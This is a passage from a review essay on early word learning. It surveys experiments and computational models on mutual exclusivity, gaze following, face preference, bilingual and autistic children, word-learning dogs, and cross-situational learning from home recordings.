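The claim about kinds is also in doubt. Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) found that nine-month-olds who watched someone communicate about an object remembered what it looked like but not where it was, and that the reverse held when the person merely reached for it. We would expect this if communication makes infants think about kinds, since they can't learn an object's kind from its location. Silverstein and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment twice, the second time with changes made after consulting one of the original researchers, and did not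 find the effect either time.

In a more encouraging result on mutual exclusivity, researchers showed 12-month-olds a familiar object and an unfamiliar one, then used a new word. The infants took the word to mean the unfamiliar object if someone had first pointed at the familiar one, but not if something non-communicative had drawn attention to the familiar one. Two laboratories working in different languages found this effect of pointing. The infants were five months younger than those who showed the disambiguation effect in Halberda's work. The result suggests that pointing led them to think of the familiar object as a member of a kind that has a name.

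### Combining the clues

Outside the laboratory, a child usually has several clues at once. Bohn and colleagues (2021) built a model of how two- to five-year-olds combine three of them. The first is word knowledge, or how sure the child is of a familiar object's name. The second is common ground, meaning what the child and the speaker have already encountered together. The third is informativeness, the expectation that speakers choose words that identify what they mean.

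Children draw some inferences of this last kind even when no new words are involved. Suppose two people are wearing glasses, one of them also has a hat, and a speaker says only "My friend has glasses." Most adults would pick the person without the hat, because a speaker who meant the other person should have mentioned the hat. Stiller and colleagues (2015) found that four-year-olds and some three-year-olds can make inferences like this.

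The model combines the clues with Bayes' rule. If r is an object the speaker might mean and w is the word she used, then:

P(r|w) ∝ P(w|r) · P(r)

P(r) is the probability that the speaker would want to talk about object r at all, and it comes from common ground. P(w|r) is the probability that an informative speaker would use word w for that object. P(w|r) is low when w is a new word and the child already knows the object's name well, which produces the disambiguation effect.

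An example with invented numbers shows how the clues interact. A child hears "dax" when a cup and some tongs are on the table. Because she already knows the word "cup", the tongs are four times as likely as the cup to be what the speaker means. If the tongs are also new to the speaker, and this alone would make them twice as likely, the combined odds are 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If the cup is new to the speaker instead, the odds for the tongs are 4 to 2, and the probability drops to 67%.

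Bohn and colleagues measured how strongly children of each age used each clue on its own, then predicted what they would do when the clues agreed or conflicted. The predictions were accurate, and better than those of models in which children ignored one of the clues. Older children differed from younger ones mainly in being more sensitive to each clue, but they combined the clues in the same way. This fits Yurovsky and Frank's finding that children get better at using gaze even when nothing competes with it. These results do not prove that children reason about minds, because a learner could combine the same clues after learning each one by association.

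### What a learner needs to read intentions

When children do use a speaker's intentions, they need some model of the speaker's mind. To find the "spoodle", a child must represent which toys the speaker can see and which toy's location the speaker already knows. To learn the name of the toy in the box, the child must remember what the adults missed while they were out of the room. In the search experiments, the child must know what the adult wants, since the adult may pick up a toy and look at it whether or not it is the one she is searching for. The child's model need not be conscious or elaborate, and a two-year-old's often fails, as Nurmsoo and Bloom's younger group showed. But it must represent the speaker as seeing and knowing different things from the child.

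A child also has to assume that the speaker said the word in order to be understood. If she took "modi" for a cough, she would learn nothing from it, even if she knew exactly what the speaker saw, wanted and remembered. Martin and colleagues (2012) tested whether infants distinguish speech from coughs in this way before they know the words being used. Twelve-month-olds watched a woman repeatedly choose one of two objects. When she could no longer reach them, she turned to another person and either said a nonsense word or coughed. After the word, infants looked longer if the other person handed her the wrong object, as though they had expected that person to understand from the word which one she wanted. After the cough, they looked about equally long whichever object she was handed.

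By the age of three or four, children don't assume that every speaker knows what a word means. Sabbagh and Baldwin (2001) found that children did not learn a word from someone who said she wasn't sure which object it named. Koenig and Harris (2005) found that four-year-olds, and sometimes three-year-olds, preferred to learn from a speaker who had named familiar things correctly. A speaker's intention to communicate is useful to the learner only if the speaker also knows what the word means. An AI agent may treat its rewards only as events to predict or obtain, in which case it has no reason to infer what the sender meant by them.

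## Comparisons of newborns, cultures, bilingual and autistic children, and dogs

Toddlers have had time to learn their biases, so comparing different kinds of learner is a better test of what is inborn. Newborns have had almost no chance to learn. Bilingual children and children whom adults rarely speak to directly have had different experience of words. Autistic children often attend to people differently, and dogs hear human words, but their brains did not evolve for language.

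Most of these comparisons are not controlled experiments, though. Researchers cannot randomly assign babies to bilingual families, for example, and groups that differ in one way usually differ in others too.

### Newborns, faces and direct gaze

Babies prefer to look at faces within an hour of birth. According to *Face processing in animal models*, they also prefer three black squares arranged as an upside-down triangle, roughly where two eyes and a mouth would be. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that babies also prefer open eyes to closed ones, their mother's face to a stranger's, and eyes that look at them to eyes that look away.

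Newborns prefer their mother's face, and since no baby could be born knowing what her mother looks like, they must learn some things about faces very quickly. Their preference for direct gaze may also be learned. Beier and Spelke (2012), in *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze*, report that newborns preferred faces with direct gaze and could follow gaze in a rudimentary way. But the babies Teresa Farroni and colleagues tested in *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (2002) were two to five days old, so people had already been looking at them for days.

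Experiments before birth avoid this problem, because a fetus cannot have learned what a face looks like by seeing one. The International Congress of Infant Studies' *At First Sight* describes a 2017 study by Reid and colleagues, in which fetuses in the last third of pregnancy turned their heads towards patterns of light that resembled a face. Ronga, Poles and colleagues (2025) report in *At First Sight* that they tracked fetuses' eyes instead and found the preference from 26 weeks of gestation.

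Animals provide similar evidence, because experimenters can control what the animals see. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* cites evidence that infant monkeys raised without seeing faces still responded more strongly to pictures of faces than to other objects. Chicks reared in the dark preferred face-like figures. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, newly hatched chicks and human newborns saw the same pictures and showed similar preferences, so whatever produces these preferences may have evolved long ago.

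Researchers disagree about why newborns look at faces. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes a theory in which an inborn detector called Conspec, tuned to the rough geometry of a face, directs the baby's attention. The baby then becomes expert at recognizing faces through a second process, Conlearn, which uses what the baby sees. The rival view is that newborns have only general visual preferences, which faces happen to satisfy. Newborns do prefer other patterns with more in the top half than the bottom, but by three months they have lost this preference and kept the one for faces. The difference between the theories may not matter much for word learning, since either mechanism would keep a baby looking at people.

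The detector's proposed location is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. The argument for this location is that newborns respond to faces while their visual cortex is still immature. A fast route would run from there through the thalamus to the amygdala. This would make the detector part of what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem.

Recordings from monkeys partly support it. *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023) found neurons in this midbrain region that responded more to faces than to other objects within 50 milliseconds, well before the face areas of the cortex. But inactivating the main relay from the eye to the cortex almost eliminated the response, so the signal seems to pass through early visual cortex on its way to the midbrain, at least in monkeys past infancy. *Neuronal processing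 of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026) found separate groups of neurons there that respond more strongly to threatening and to fearful faces, but notes that the steps of the supposed route to the amygdala remain unclear.

Babies probably start life with something that draws them to faces, wherever in the brain it is. This is much simpler than reading intentions, because a newborn can stare at a pair of eyes without knowing that eyes see.

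### Learning to follow gaze from simple rewards

A liking for faces might still be enough to start gaze following. Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues tested this with a computer model in *Gaze following* (2006). They built on an earlier proposal by Chris Moore and Valerie Corkum that infants learn from experience that a caregiver's gaze helps them find interesting things.

In the model, a simulated infant and caregiver face each other, surrounded by ten regions of space. One region contains something interesting, which moves every second or two. Each time it moves, the caregiver looks at its new location with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise looks somewhere else at random. The infant receives a reward of 1 for looking at the caregiver, 1 for looking at the interesting thing and 0 for looking at an empty region. The reward from any sight fades as the infant keeps looking and recovers once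 she looks away, which discourages staring at one thing.

At first the infant does not know what the direction of the caregiver's head means. She learns by temporal difference learning, a standard method for training a value function. For each state s (here, the direction of the caregiver's head) and each action a (a place to look), she keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the reward to come. After each glance she compares the estimate with what happened:

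δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Here r is the reward she just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ, which the researchers set at 0.8, makes later rewards count for less. She then adds a small fraction of δ to Q(s,a). If a glance turns out better than expected, δ is positive, and she becomes more likely to look the same way the next time the caregiver's head is in that position.

A simulated infant who looks where the caregiver is looking finds the interesting thing about 75% of the time. Each of the nine other regions contains it only about 3% of the time (0.25 / 9). The infant first learned to keep returning to the caregiver's face, then gradually learned to look where the caregiver looked. When the researchers lowered the caregiver's reliability from 0.75 to 0.25, the infant hardly learned to follow gaze at all.

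The outcome also depended on the size of the rewards, which Triesch and colleagues changed to imitate autism and Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. Many autistic children show less interest in faces, and some find eye contact unpleasant, while children with Williams syndrome are unusually drawn to faces.

| Simulated infant | Reward for caregiver | Reward for interesting thing | Time looking at caregiver | Time looking at interesting thing | Gaze following |
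|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 1 | 49% | 14% | Develops |
| Autism-like | −1 | 1 | 1% | 11% | Almost none |
| Williams-like | 5 | 0.5 | 51% | 5% | Little |

The autism-like infant rarely looked at the caregiver, so she had few chances to learn, but she slowly learned what head directions meant. She became more likely to follow the caregiver's gaze when she did look at the face, but she still seldom looked. This matches a finding by Leekam and colleagues (1997) that autistic children can follow gaze when asked, though they may rarely do so unprompted. The Williams-like infant had the opposite problem. She found the face so rewarding that it made little difference where she looked between glances at it.

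The model shows that these ingredients can produce gaze following, not that real infants learn it this way. Triesch and colleagues chose several of the settings without data, and their simulated caregiver ignores the infant. In an experiment by Corkum and Moore (1998), eight-month-olds learned to follow an adult's gaze when an interesting sight rewarded them for it. But they were harder to train to look in the opposite direction, and if only reward mattered, both should be equally easy. Triesch and colleagues reply that a turning head pulls an infant's eyes the same way. That small pull need not come from reward, and they accept that some inborn tendency of this sort may start the learning.

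Infants' mistakes also suggest that they follow head turns before they understand sight. In *The development of gaze following and its relation to language* (Brooks and Meltzoff, 2005), an adult turned her head towards an object with her eyes either open or closed. Infants of 10 and 11 months followed the turn more often when her eyes were open. Nine-month-olds followed it about as often in both cases, as we would expect if they had learned only that heads point towards interesting things.

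Another finding fits the model less well. Deligianni, Senju and colleagues, in *Automated Gaze-Contingent Objects Elicit Orientation Following in 8-Month-Old Infants*, used an eye tracker to make objects on a screen react whenever an infant looked at them. The objects had no human features, but infants still looked in the direction the objects turned. A habit learned from human heads should not extend so easily to things that look nothing like heads. Infants may therefore follow the direction of anything that responds to them, and nothing in the model would produce this.

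### Learning about hands and gaze from moved objects

Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, asked how infants come to recognize hands, which are small, change shape constantly and seldom stand out in a scene. Standard methods for finding objects in images did not on their own pick out hands, even from large amounts of data.

The researchers gave their program a detector for "mover events", in which a moving patch of the image touches a stationary patch and makes it move or change. The detector has no built-in concept of a hand, or even of an object. Yet in about 65 minutes of video of people moving around and handling things, roughly 65% of the patches it marked contained hands. The researchers also tried marking patches that were visually striking, that probably contained an object, or that were typical of images of people. With each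 method, fewer than 2% of the patches contained hands.

The program then used the marked patches as examples of a category. At first, it was right 97% of the time when it classified something as a hand, but it found only 2% of the hands, mostly those grasping something. It improved by tracking each hand for up to two seconds, which gave it pictures of the same hand in other positions, and by learning where hands usually are in relation to the face and arms. After three rounds, its performance approached that of a program trained on examples that people had labelled.

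The program then used hands to learn about gaze. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the program paired the image of the person's face at the start of each mover event with the direction from the face to the event. After training on seven people, it estimated where an eighth was looking almost as accurately as human observers did from the same pictures.

This is the best demonstration here of how a crude built-in signal can lead to a concept nobody built in. But the program needed more than the mover detector, and came with a face detector, a way of tracking moving things and a method for linking hands to faces. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether real infants are born sensitive to mover events or learn to notice them early.

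Triesch's model infant learns from rewards for pleasant sights, while Ullman's program has no rewards and uses mover events to label its own examples. Since both models can produce a form of gaze following, we can't tell from infants' gaze following alone which of these starting points they have. Neither model represents what the other person wants or means, which two-year-olds seemed to need to understand in the search experiments.

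### Whether joint attention is itself rewarding

The infant in Triesch's model follows gaze only to find interesting things. Human infants also hold things up and point at them, apparently just to share attention. If sharing attention is rewarding in itself, children have another reason to seek out situations where they learn words.

In *Minds made for sharing* (2010), Leonhard Schilbach and colleagues looked for such a reward in the brain. Twenty-one volunteers lay in a scanner while an eye tracker recorded where they looked and a character on a screen responded. The volunteers believed another person controlled the character, but a computer did. When they led the character's gaze to an object, activity rose in the ventral striatum, a region closely involved in reward. When they followed its gaze, activity rose instead in the medial prefrontal cortex, which earlier research had linked to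 thinking about other people.

Other scanning studies fit this pattern. Redcay et al. (2010) found more activity in the ventral striatum when people interacted with a live experimenter than when they watched a recording. But when the researchers compared following the experimenter's gaze with finding the same target alone, the difference appeared in regions involved in understanding others. Pfeiffer et al. found that the ventral striatum was active when people thought their partner was human, and attention networks were active when they thought it was a computer, although a computer controlled the partner in both cases. Gordon, Eilbott and colleagues (2013), in *Social, reward, and attention brain networks*, also found that reward regions were involved when a partner responded to a person's attempt to share attention.

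Leading someone's attention therefore seems more rewarding than following it, and the belief that another person is there seems to matter. But unlike infants, these volunteers had years of experience in which shared attention led to conversation, help and approval, so they could have learned to find it rewarding. Activity in the ventral striatum also doesn't prove that they felt pleasure, although Schilbach's volunteers gave ratings that supported that interpretation. The studies make an inborn social reward more plausible but don't show that one exists.

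### Growing up with two or three languages

A child who hears both "dog" and "perro" for the same animal has good evidence that things can have more than one name. If children learn mutual exclusivity from experience, bilingual children should show less of it.

Krista Byers-Heinlein and Janet Werker (2009) tested this with infants of 17 and 18 months. When infants heard a new word, monolinguals looked clearly longer at the unfamiliar object than at the familiar one, bilinguals looked only slightly longer, and trilinguals showed no difference. All three groups looked at the right object when they heard a word they knew. These results are consistent with each additional language weakening the bias.

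Later studies examined what the difference depends on. Byers-Heinlein and Werker (2013) found that bilingual infants who knew many pairs of words with the same meaning did not show the disambiguation effect, while those who knew few such pairs did. Houston-Price and colleagues (2010) found no such relation, although the bilingual infants in their study did not show the effect.

One experiment suggests that monolingual and bilingual infants can reach different conclusions about a word's meaning. *Patterns of Mutual Exclusivity and Retention*, by Rocha-Hidalgo, Feller and colleagues, describes how Kandhadai and colleagues (2017) showed 18-month-olds a dog and called it "dog", then showed them an aqua dog and called it a "zabe". They also showed them a purple cat and called it "cat". The infants then heard "zabe" while they looked at an aqua cat and a purple dog. Monolinguals looked longer at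 the aqua cat, as if "zabe" named the colour, while bilinguals looked longer at the purple dog, as if "zabe" were another word for dog.

By age two, the difference between monolingual and bilingual children is harder to find. Rocha-Hidalgo and colleagues visited 125 two-year-olds at home, 44 of them bilingual, and asked for unfamiliar objects by new names. The two groups chose equally well, but after a delay the monolinguals showed some memory of the names and the bilinguals performed at chance. In an earlier study by Kalashnikova and colleagues, bilingual children remembered such words at 18 months but not at 24. Kalashnikova suggested that bilingual children discover around their second birthday that mutual exclusivity is a poor guide to words, and stop using it to learn them.

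*When Language Background Does Not Matter* (Bleijlevens, Ciesla and Behne, 2025) compared 37 monolingual and 37 bilingual three-year-olds who all had German as a first language. The two groups did equally well on the standard task and on one with two nameless objects, only one of which the speaker had already seen. They also remembered the words equally well after five minutes. On average, 43% of what the bilingual children heard was in their other language, so a lack of exposure to it does not explain the similar results. Among the children who took a German vocabulary test, the bilinguals scored 7.1 out of 20 and the monolinguals 11.0.

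Each child had only one trial of each task, so the study could have missed a small difference. But it is evidence against the idea that bilingual children give up mutual exclusivity. A simpler explanation is that the effect appears later in bilingual infants because they know fewer words in the language of the test. By three, nearly every child knows the name of the familiar object in this study, a car.

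Even monolingual children take the speaker into account when applying the one-label rule. *Flexible Use of Mutual Exclusivity in Word Learning* (Kalashnikova, Mattock and Monaghan, 2015) found that four- and five-year-olds accepted two names for one object when they watched videos of the people who used them, but not when they only heard recordings. Bilingual children see people use different names for the same object every day.

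Studies of bilingual infants show that experience affects when mutual exclusivity appears, and perhaps how strong it is, but they can't show whether it is inborn or learned. The weak effect in trilinguals could mean that experience overrode an inborn assumption or that they never learned the habit. Bilingual and monolingual children's equal performance at age three doesn't show that the bias is inborn either, because bilingual children still mostly hear one everyday name for each thing within each language and so could have learned it.

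### Communities where adults seldom address infants

Much of the research on joint attention comes from places where parents often play with babies and name things for them. This is uncommon in many other communities. Cristia and colleagues (2019) estimated that among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, people talk to any one child under four for less than a minute per daylight hour.

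Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) made daylong recordings of ten children under three in a Tseltal Mayan village in southern Mexico. People spoke directly to each child for about 3.6 minutes an hour, and no more to older children than to younger ones. Yet as far as the recordings could show, the children babbled, said their first words and began to combine words at about the usual ages. So children probably do not need adults to follow their gaze and name what they see in order to start talking on time.

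Direct speech can still matter. At 3.6 minutes an hour, a child who is awake for 12 hours hears about 43 minutes of it a day. Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow (2012) studied Yucatec Mayan children, who also hear much of their language in other people's conversations. The number of different words that adults said to a child at 24 months predicted her later vocabulary, but the number she overheard did not. Children may need a different amount of help to start talking than to build a large vocabulary.

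A child who overhears two adults still has to work out what they are looking at and talking about, and they don't check that she is following. Two-year-olds can do this in the laboratory. Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan (2001) found that they learned a new object's name as well from a conversation between adults as from an adult who spoke to them. So these communities are evidence against a need for frequent teaching, but not against a need for social understanding, which their children may rely on more.

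The samples are small, and first words are a coarse measure. A delay of a month or two, or a difference in which words children learn first, would be easy to miss in ten children.

### Autistic children

Autistic children are often less likely than other children to share attention with people, especially by showing them things. Researchers have therefore studied autistic children to find out which ways of learning words depend on attention to the speaker. If a way of learning words works well in children who rarely use a speaker's gaze, it probably doesn't depend on gaze.

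Baron-Cohen, Baldwin and Crowson (1997) gave autistic children Baldwin's task, in which an adult looks at one toy and names it while the child is looking at another. Only 29% linked the word to the adult's toy, compared with 71% of children at a similar language level who had intellectual disabilities but not autism. Many of the autistic children linked the word to the toy they were looking at themselves, a mistake that typically developing infants avoid by 16 or 17 months.

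Preissler and Carey (2005) gave autistic children a similar task and also tested mutual exclusivity. The children again had trouble using the speaker's gaze, but when they heard a new word and saw a familiar and an unfamiliar object, they chose the unfamiliar one about as reliably as typical toddlers did. This is some evidence against the view that children avoid the familiar object by reasoning about what the speaker would have said.

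De Marchena and colleagues (2011) tested autistic children and adolescents with facts as well as words. Those with larger vocabularies were more likely to treat two words as naming different objects, while those with better social skills were more likely to treat two facts as being about different objects. Diesendruck and Markson had allowed that words and facts might differ in this way.

Tek and colleagues (2008) followed autistic two-year-olds for a year, alongside younger typically developing children whose language was at a similar level at the start. The typically developing children came to extend new names to objects of the same shape, a tendency called the shape bias. The autistic children did not, although they learned many object names over the same period. This counts against the simple version of the theory that learning enough nouns produces the bias, and it shows that children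 can build a vocabulary without it.

Later findings are less clear. Luyster and Lord (2009) compared 21 young autistic children with 21 typical toddlers who said about as many words, and found few differences, even when the children had to use social information to find the right object. Field, Allen and Lewis (2016) found that autistic children extended names by shape if their language was above the level of a typical child of about four and a half, while those with less language did not. They concluded that the bias is delayed in autism rather than absent. Hartley, Bird and Monaghan (2019) found that autistic and typical children with similar vocabularies both used mutual exclusivity to pick out new objects, and both then had trouble remembering the words.

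Part of the conflict comes from which children researchers compare. Autistic children differ greatly from one another, and one who has the vocabulary of a typical toddler is usually several years older, so she may have found another way to solve the task. Matching children on vocabulary can also hide a difficulty, since it leaves out those whose trouble with gaze kept them from learning many words.

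Babies may differ from birth in how much they like faces. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* describes newborns with a family history of autism who did not show the usual preference for face-like patterns and looked longer at upside-down faces. Triesch's model would require such an early difference if a weaker reward for faces is the first step towards trouble with gaze. But many babies with this family history never become autistic, and nobody has yet followed the same children from newborn face preference through gaze to word learning.

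### Dogs

Dogs are a useful comparison because anything they can do with words requires nothing specific to human language. Following human gaze is relevant to learning words, and Triesch and colleagues cite evidence that dogs do it about as well as infants of six to nine months, whereas wolves do not seem to.

Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004) tested Rico, a border collie who knew the names of about 200 objects, mostly toys. They placed one new toy among seven familiar ones in another room, and his owner asked for it by a name Rico had never heard. Rico brought the new toy in seven of ten sessions. Four weeks later, he picked out one of these new toys among eight others in three of six attempts.

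Rico left the new toy alone when his owner asked for a familiar one, so he wasn't just fetching whatever was new. But Markman and Abelev (2004) pointed out that he might go for the newest toy whenever he didn't recognize the word. This is the novelty explanation again, and it is harder to rule out in a dog. Bloom (2004) asked whether Rico understood "sock" as a word for a sock or only as part of a command to fetch one.

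Dogs may not learn names by exclusion. Fugazza and colleagues (2021) tested two dogs with large vocabularies. When they heard a new name, both dogs picked out the new toy from among familiar ones, but they did not learn the name that way. They did learn a name after hearing it only four times while playing with their owners, although the memory soon faded.

Dogs also extend words differently. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012) taught new names for objects to Gable, another border collie, and then offered him objects that matched the named ones in size, texture or shape. After a short time with an object, he extended its name to things of a similar size. After a longer time, he went by texture. He never used shape, the feature toddlers use. Size and texture may matter more to an animal that picks things up in its mouth. Gable is a single dog, but he shows that a learner can acquire names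 for objects and extend them by a feature other than shape.

Recent studies have tested larger groups of the rare dogs that learn many names. Fugazza and colleagues (2025) had owners use one word for toys they tugged with and another for toys they threw, although the toys in each group did not look alike. The dogs then played with new toys in one of the two ways without hearing either word. When their owners later asked for a toy by one of the words, the dogs tended to extend the word by function, bringing a new toy they had played with in the matching way.

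Dror and colleagues (2026) tested whether such dogs can learn by overhearing. Owners named a new toy while talking either to the dog or to another person as the dog watched. Seven of ten dogs learned the names in both conditions. Most also learned when the owner showed the toy, put it in a bucket and named it only once it was out of sight, much as in Baldwin's bucket task with toddlers. Ordinary border collies did not learn from overheard talk.

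The gifted dogs are so unusual that they reveal little about dogs in general, and their owners have played naming games with them for years. They do show that learning an object's name from other people's talk requires nothing unique to humans. But the dogs may not be thinking about what their owners mean, since a learner can pass the bucket test by remembering where things were, as Samuelson and colleagues showed with toddlers.

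### Which aids come apart

Mutual exclusivity and the use of a speaker's gaze are the most clearly separable abilities. Some autistic children used mutual exclusivity but made little use of gaze. The two dogs in Fugazza's study came close to the reverse, since they learned names in play but not by exclusion. A learner could therefore have either ability without the other, and a theory that reduces one to the other has to explain these cases. The evidence that the two are separate is weaker for typical toddlers, who have both and may well combine them.

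Bilingual two-year-olds and Fugazza's two dogs add to the evidence that choosing the right object is separate from remembering its name.

The autistic children in Tek's study and the dog Gable learned object names without a shape bias, so the bias doesn't seem necessary for learning words. It looks more like a habit that suits certain learners and vocabularies. The dogs that grouped toys by use show that learners can rely on what they do with objects instead of on shape.

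If either model is right, gaze following does not need to be inborn, but babies need a starting point for learning it. The best candidate is the preference for faces, because it is present before a baby has had any chance to learn it from seeing faces. There is no comparable evidence that mutual exclusivity or the shape bias is inborn, and both appear only after months of hearing words.

These comparisons provide little evidence about the whole-object bias. A dog sent to fetch a toy can only bring back the whole toy, and the tests with autistic and bilingual children mostly offered a choice between whole objects. The case that this bias is inborn still depends on the earlier experiments with infants.

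## Recordings of how children hear words at home

In most of the experiments described so far, an adult named one of two or three things in front of a child. At home, though, a parent may say "shoe" to a toddler who is surrounded by dozens of objects, or talk about a zoo that is miles away. How much a child needs to rely on biases or on reading the speaker's intentions depends on how ambiguous naming is in ordinary life, which researchers can estimate from recordings.

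### Guessing words from silent video

One way to estimate it is the human simulation method. Researchers film parents with their children, mute the video and insert a beep where the parent said a particular word. Adults then watch the clip and guess the word. Without the sound, they are in roughly the position of a one-year-old, who hears the whole sentence but understands little of it.

Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998), in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, used recordings of four mothers playing with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months. Eighty-four students tried to identify the nouns and verbs the mothers used most often. After seeing six uses of a word, they identified 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. No student guessed "think", "know" or "love", although they all had those concepts. So children may learn most verbs later than nouns because scenes reveal too little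 about what verbs mean, not because the ideas are too hard.

Other students also received information about the nouns and grammar in the mothers' sentences, and identified more of the verbs. A child can't use this information until she knows some words, so Trueswell et al. (2016) regard finding referents from the scene alone as the necessary first step.

Seeing more uses of a word helped on average, but it also encouraged vague guesses. Participants guessed "look" and "toy" more often as they saw more clips, and for 18 of the 24 verbs the most common final guess was wrong. Somebody is looking at something in almost every scene, so a learner who searches for what all the scenes have in common can easily settle on a meaning that is too general. The size principle, which favours narrower meanings, would prevent this only if the learner were considering the right meaning.

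In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) estimated how often adults can identify a word from a single scene. They used 288 clips of parents with children aged 12 to 15 months, covering 48 common nouns and verbs. In only 7% of the clips did at least half of the adults guess the word, and in 90% fewer than a third did. All the clear clips were of nouns for whole objects, such as "ball" and "horse". Even for these nouns, there were about five unclear clips for each clear one.

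*Quality of early parent input predicts child vocabulary 3 years later* (Cartmill, Armstrong and colleagues, 2013) used the method to compare 50 Chicago families, filmed when the children were 14 and 18 months old. The researchers chose ten clips from each family in which a parent said a concrete noun. The 218 adults who watched the clips guessed 22% of the words correctly on average, but the figure ranged from 5% to 38% across parents.

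Children whose parents' words were easier to guess had larger vocabularies at four and a half. How easy the words were to guess accounted for 12% of the variation in vocabulary, the amount the parents talked accounted for 13%, and the two together accounted for 22%. Better-educated and wealthier parents talked more, but their words were no easier to guess.

The adults might have guessed some words from the child's reaction, so the clips might partly measure what the child already knew. Cartmill and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without words the child was known to say, and the relationship remained. The relationship is still only a correlation. Parents who name things clearly may also help their children in other ways, or the children may have inherited some of the same abilities.

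Adults are also imperfect stand-ins for infants. They already know the words they are trying to guess and have years of practice at understanding people, which should make the task easier, but they don't know the family's routines and can't touch anything in the scene. Medina and colleagues gave a shorter version of the task to preschoolers, who also did better on the clear clips (53% correct) than on the unclear ones (22%). This suggests children and adults find the same scenes informative, but a preschooler knows far more than a one-year-old.

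### Adding up scenes or keeping one guess

If most scenes are ambiguous, children might work out what a word means by combining several of them. Suppose a child hears "mipen" and "dax" while looking at a ball and a shoe, and later hears "mipen" and "moop" while looking at a ball and a cup. The child can't tell what "mipen" means from either scene alone, but only the ball was there both times. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. Linda Smith and Chen Yu reported in 2008 that infants could learn words from a series of scenes like these. They proposed that learners keep track of how often each word occurs with each object and gradually settle on the most frequent pairing.

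Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013) argue in *Propose but verify* that a learner who hears a new word guesses one meaning and forgets the alternatives. If the guess fits the next time she hears the word, she keeps it. Otherwise she drops it and guesses again.

A test at the end of the experiment cannot easily distinguish these accounts, because single guesses can also produce what looks like gradual learning. Imagine that five pictures appear with a word each time, the right one is always among them, and no wrong one appears twice. A learner who remembers only her last guess has a 20% chance of being right the first time. The second time it is 36% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), and after n encounters it is:

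1 − 0.8ⁿ

By the fifth encounter this comes to 67%. Each learner gets the word all at once, but the average over many learners rises smoothly.

Trueswell and colleagues therefore recorded every guess. Fifteen students heard 12 invented words five times each, and each time they clicked on one of five pictures. Their accuracy rose over the experiment. But when a student had guessed wrong the last time a word came up, the next guess was right only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The right picture had been on the screen both times, yet the students seemed not to remember it, and their eye movements showed no sign that they did. Trueswell and colleagues reached the same conclusion in two further experiments, in which some displays had only two pictures.

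Medina and colleagues had found something similar with their videos. They showed 64 adults a series of clips for each word, mixed in with clips for other words. Some people saw a clear clip first, followed by four unclear ones. Others saw the clear clip third or last. By the end, people who saw the clear clip first identified 37% of the words, compared with about 10% for those who saw it later. A learner who adds up evidence should do equally well in any order. People who saw only unclear clips did not improve.

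Early wrong guesses seem to have made later guesses less accurate. In another experiment, people took a break of one to three days before they saw the clear clip. When that clip came last, 47% of their guesses about it were right, compared with 22% without a break, apparently because they had forgotten their earlier guesses.

Medina and colleagues suggest that even if children keep only one guess at a word's meaning, they rarely end up with a wrong one, such as calling shoes "wheels", because later scenes seldom support a wrong guess. In their experiment, only 133 of 1,536 wrong guesses fitted the next clip, even by a generous standard.

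These experiments tested whether adults could name the exact word. *Learning Partial Word Meanings From Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events* (Schoener, Johnson and Suanda, 2025) tested whether ambiguous scenes can teach part of a word's meaning. The researchers took pages from children's picture books, removed the text and showed adults nine pages for each invented word. The adults then chose which of two new pages was more likely to contain the word, and guessed what it meant. Each of the two experiments had sixty participants, and the second used only pages from which nobody in an earlier test had guessed the right noun.

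| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Right noun from a single page, in earlier tests | 4% | 0% |
| Right noun after nine pages | 56% | 29% |
| Right choice of page when the noun was wrong (chance 50%) | 66% | 68% |

People who didn't work out that a word meant "apple" often still learned something about it, perhaps that it was a kind of food or belonged in a kitchen. Schoener and colleagues point out that this doesn't show how they learned it. Someone who combined evidence from many pages would tend to choose the right new page, but so would someone who kept only the wrong guess "fruit".

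The rise from 4% to 56% also suggests that scenes which reveal almost nothing on their own can reveal a good deal together. But conditions were much easier than in Medina's experiment. The pages for each word came one after another, and every page showed the thing the word named. At home, parents often talk about things that aren't there, and a child may not hear the same word again for days. So ambiguous scenes can help, but how much they help at home probably depends on how close together they come and how much a toddler remembers.

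### The toddler's own view

Medina and colleagues used clips filmed from across the room, which may have made the scenes look more ambiguous than they were for the child. Schoener and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Yurovsky, Smith and Yu that compared this view with one from a camera on the toddler's head. Each clip was ambiguous on its own. Adults got better at identifying a word after watching several clips of it filmed from the toddler's view, but not after watching several filmed from across the room.

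Smith, Yu and Pereira, in *Not your mother's view*, put small cameras on the foreheads of toddlers and their parents while they played with toys together. The toddler's camera often showed a single object, so close that it blocked the view of everything else. This can happen because toddlers have short arms and hold things near their faces.

The same research group later tested which toy names toddlers had learned from this kind of play, and examined the video from around the moments when parents had said those names. Toddlers learned names when their view was uncluttered as the parent spoke. Parents and toddlers both helped create these moments by how they handled the toys. But the researchers did not control what the toddlers saw, so a toddler who was already interested in a toy may have both held it closer and remembered its name better. The samples were also small, with only 12 toddlers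 in one study.

Parents who want to name what a toddler is attending to can often tell from the toddler's hands. When several toys lie close together, hands are a more precise guide than the direction of the toddler's eyes, because a hand touches only one or two toys and people tend to look at what they are handling. In *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, Yu and Smith (2013) tracked the eyes of one-year-olds and their parents as they played. They found that the one-year-olds seldom looked at their parents' faces, and that the pairs often looked at the same toy because one of them was holding it.

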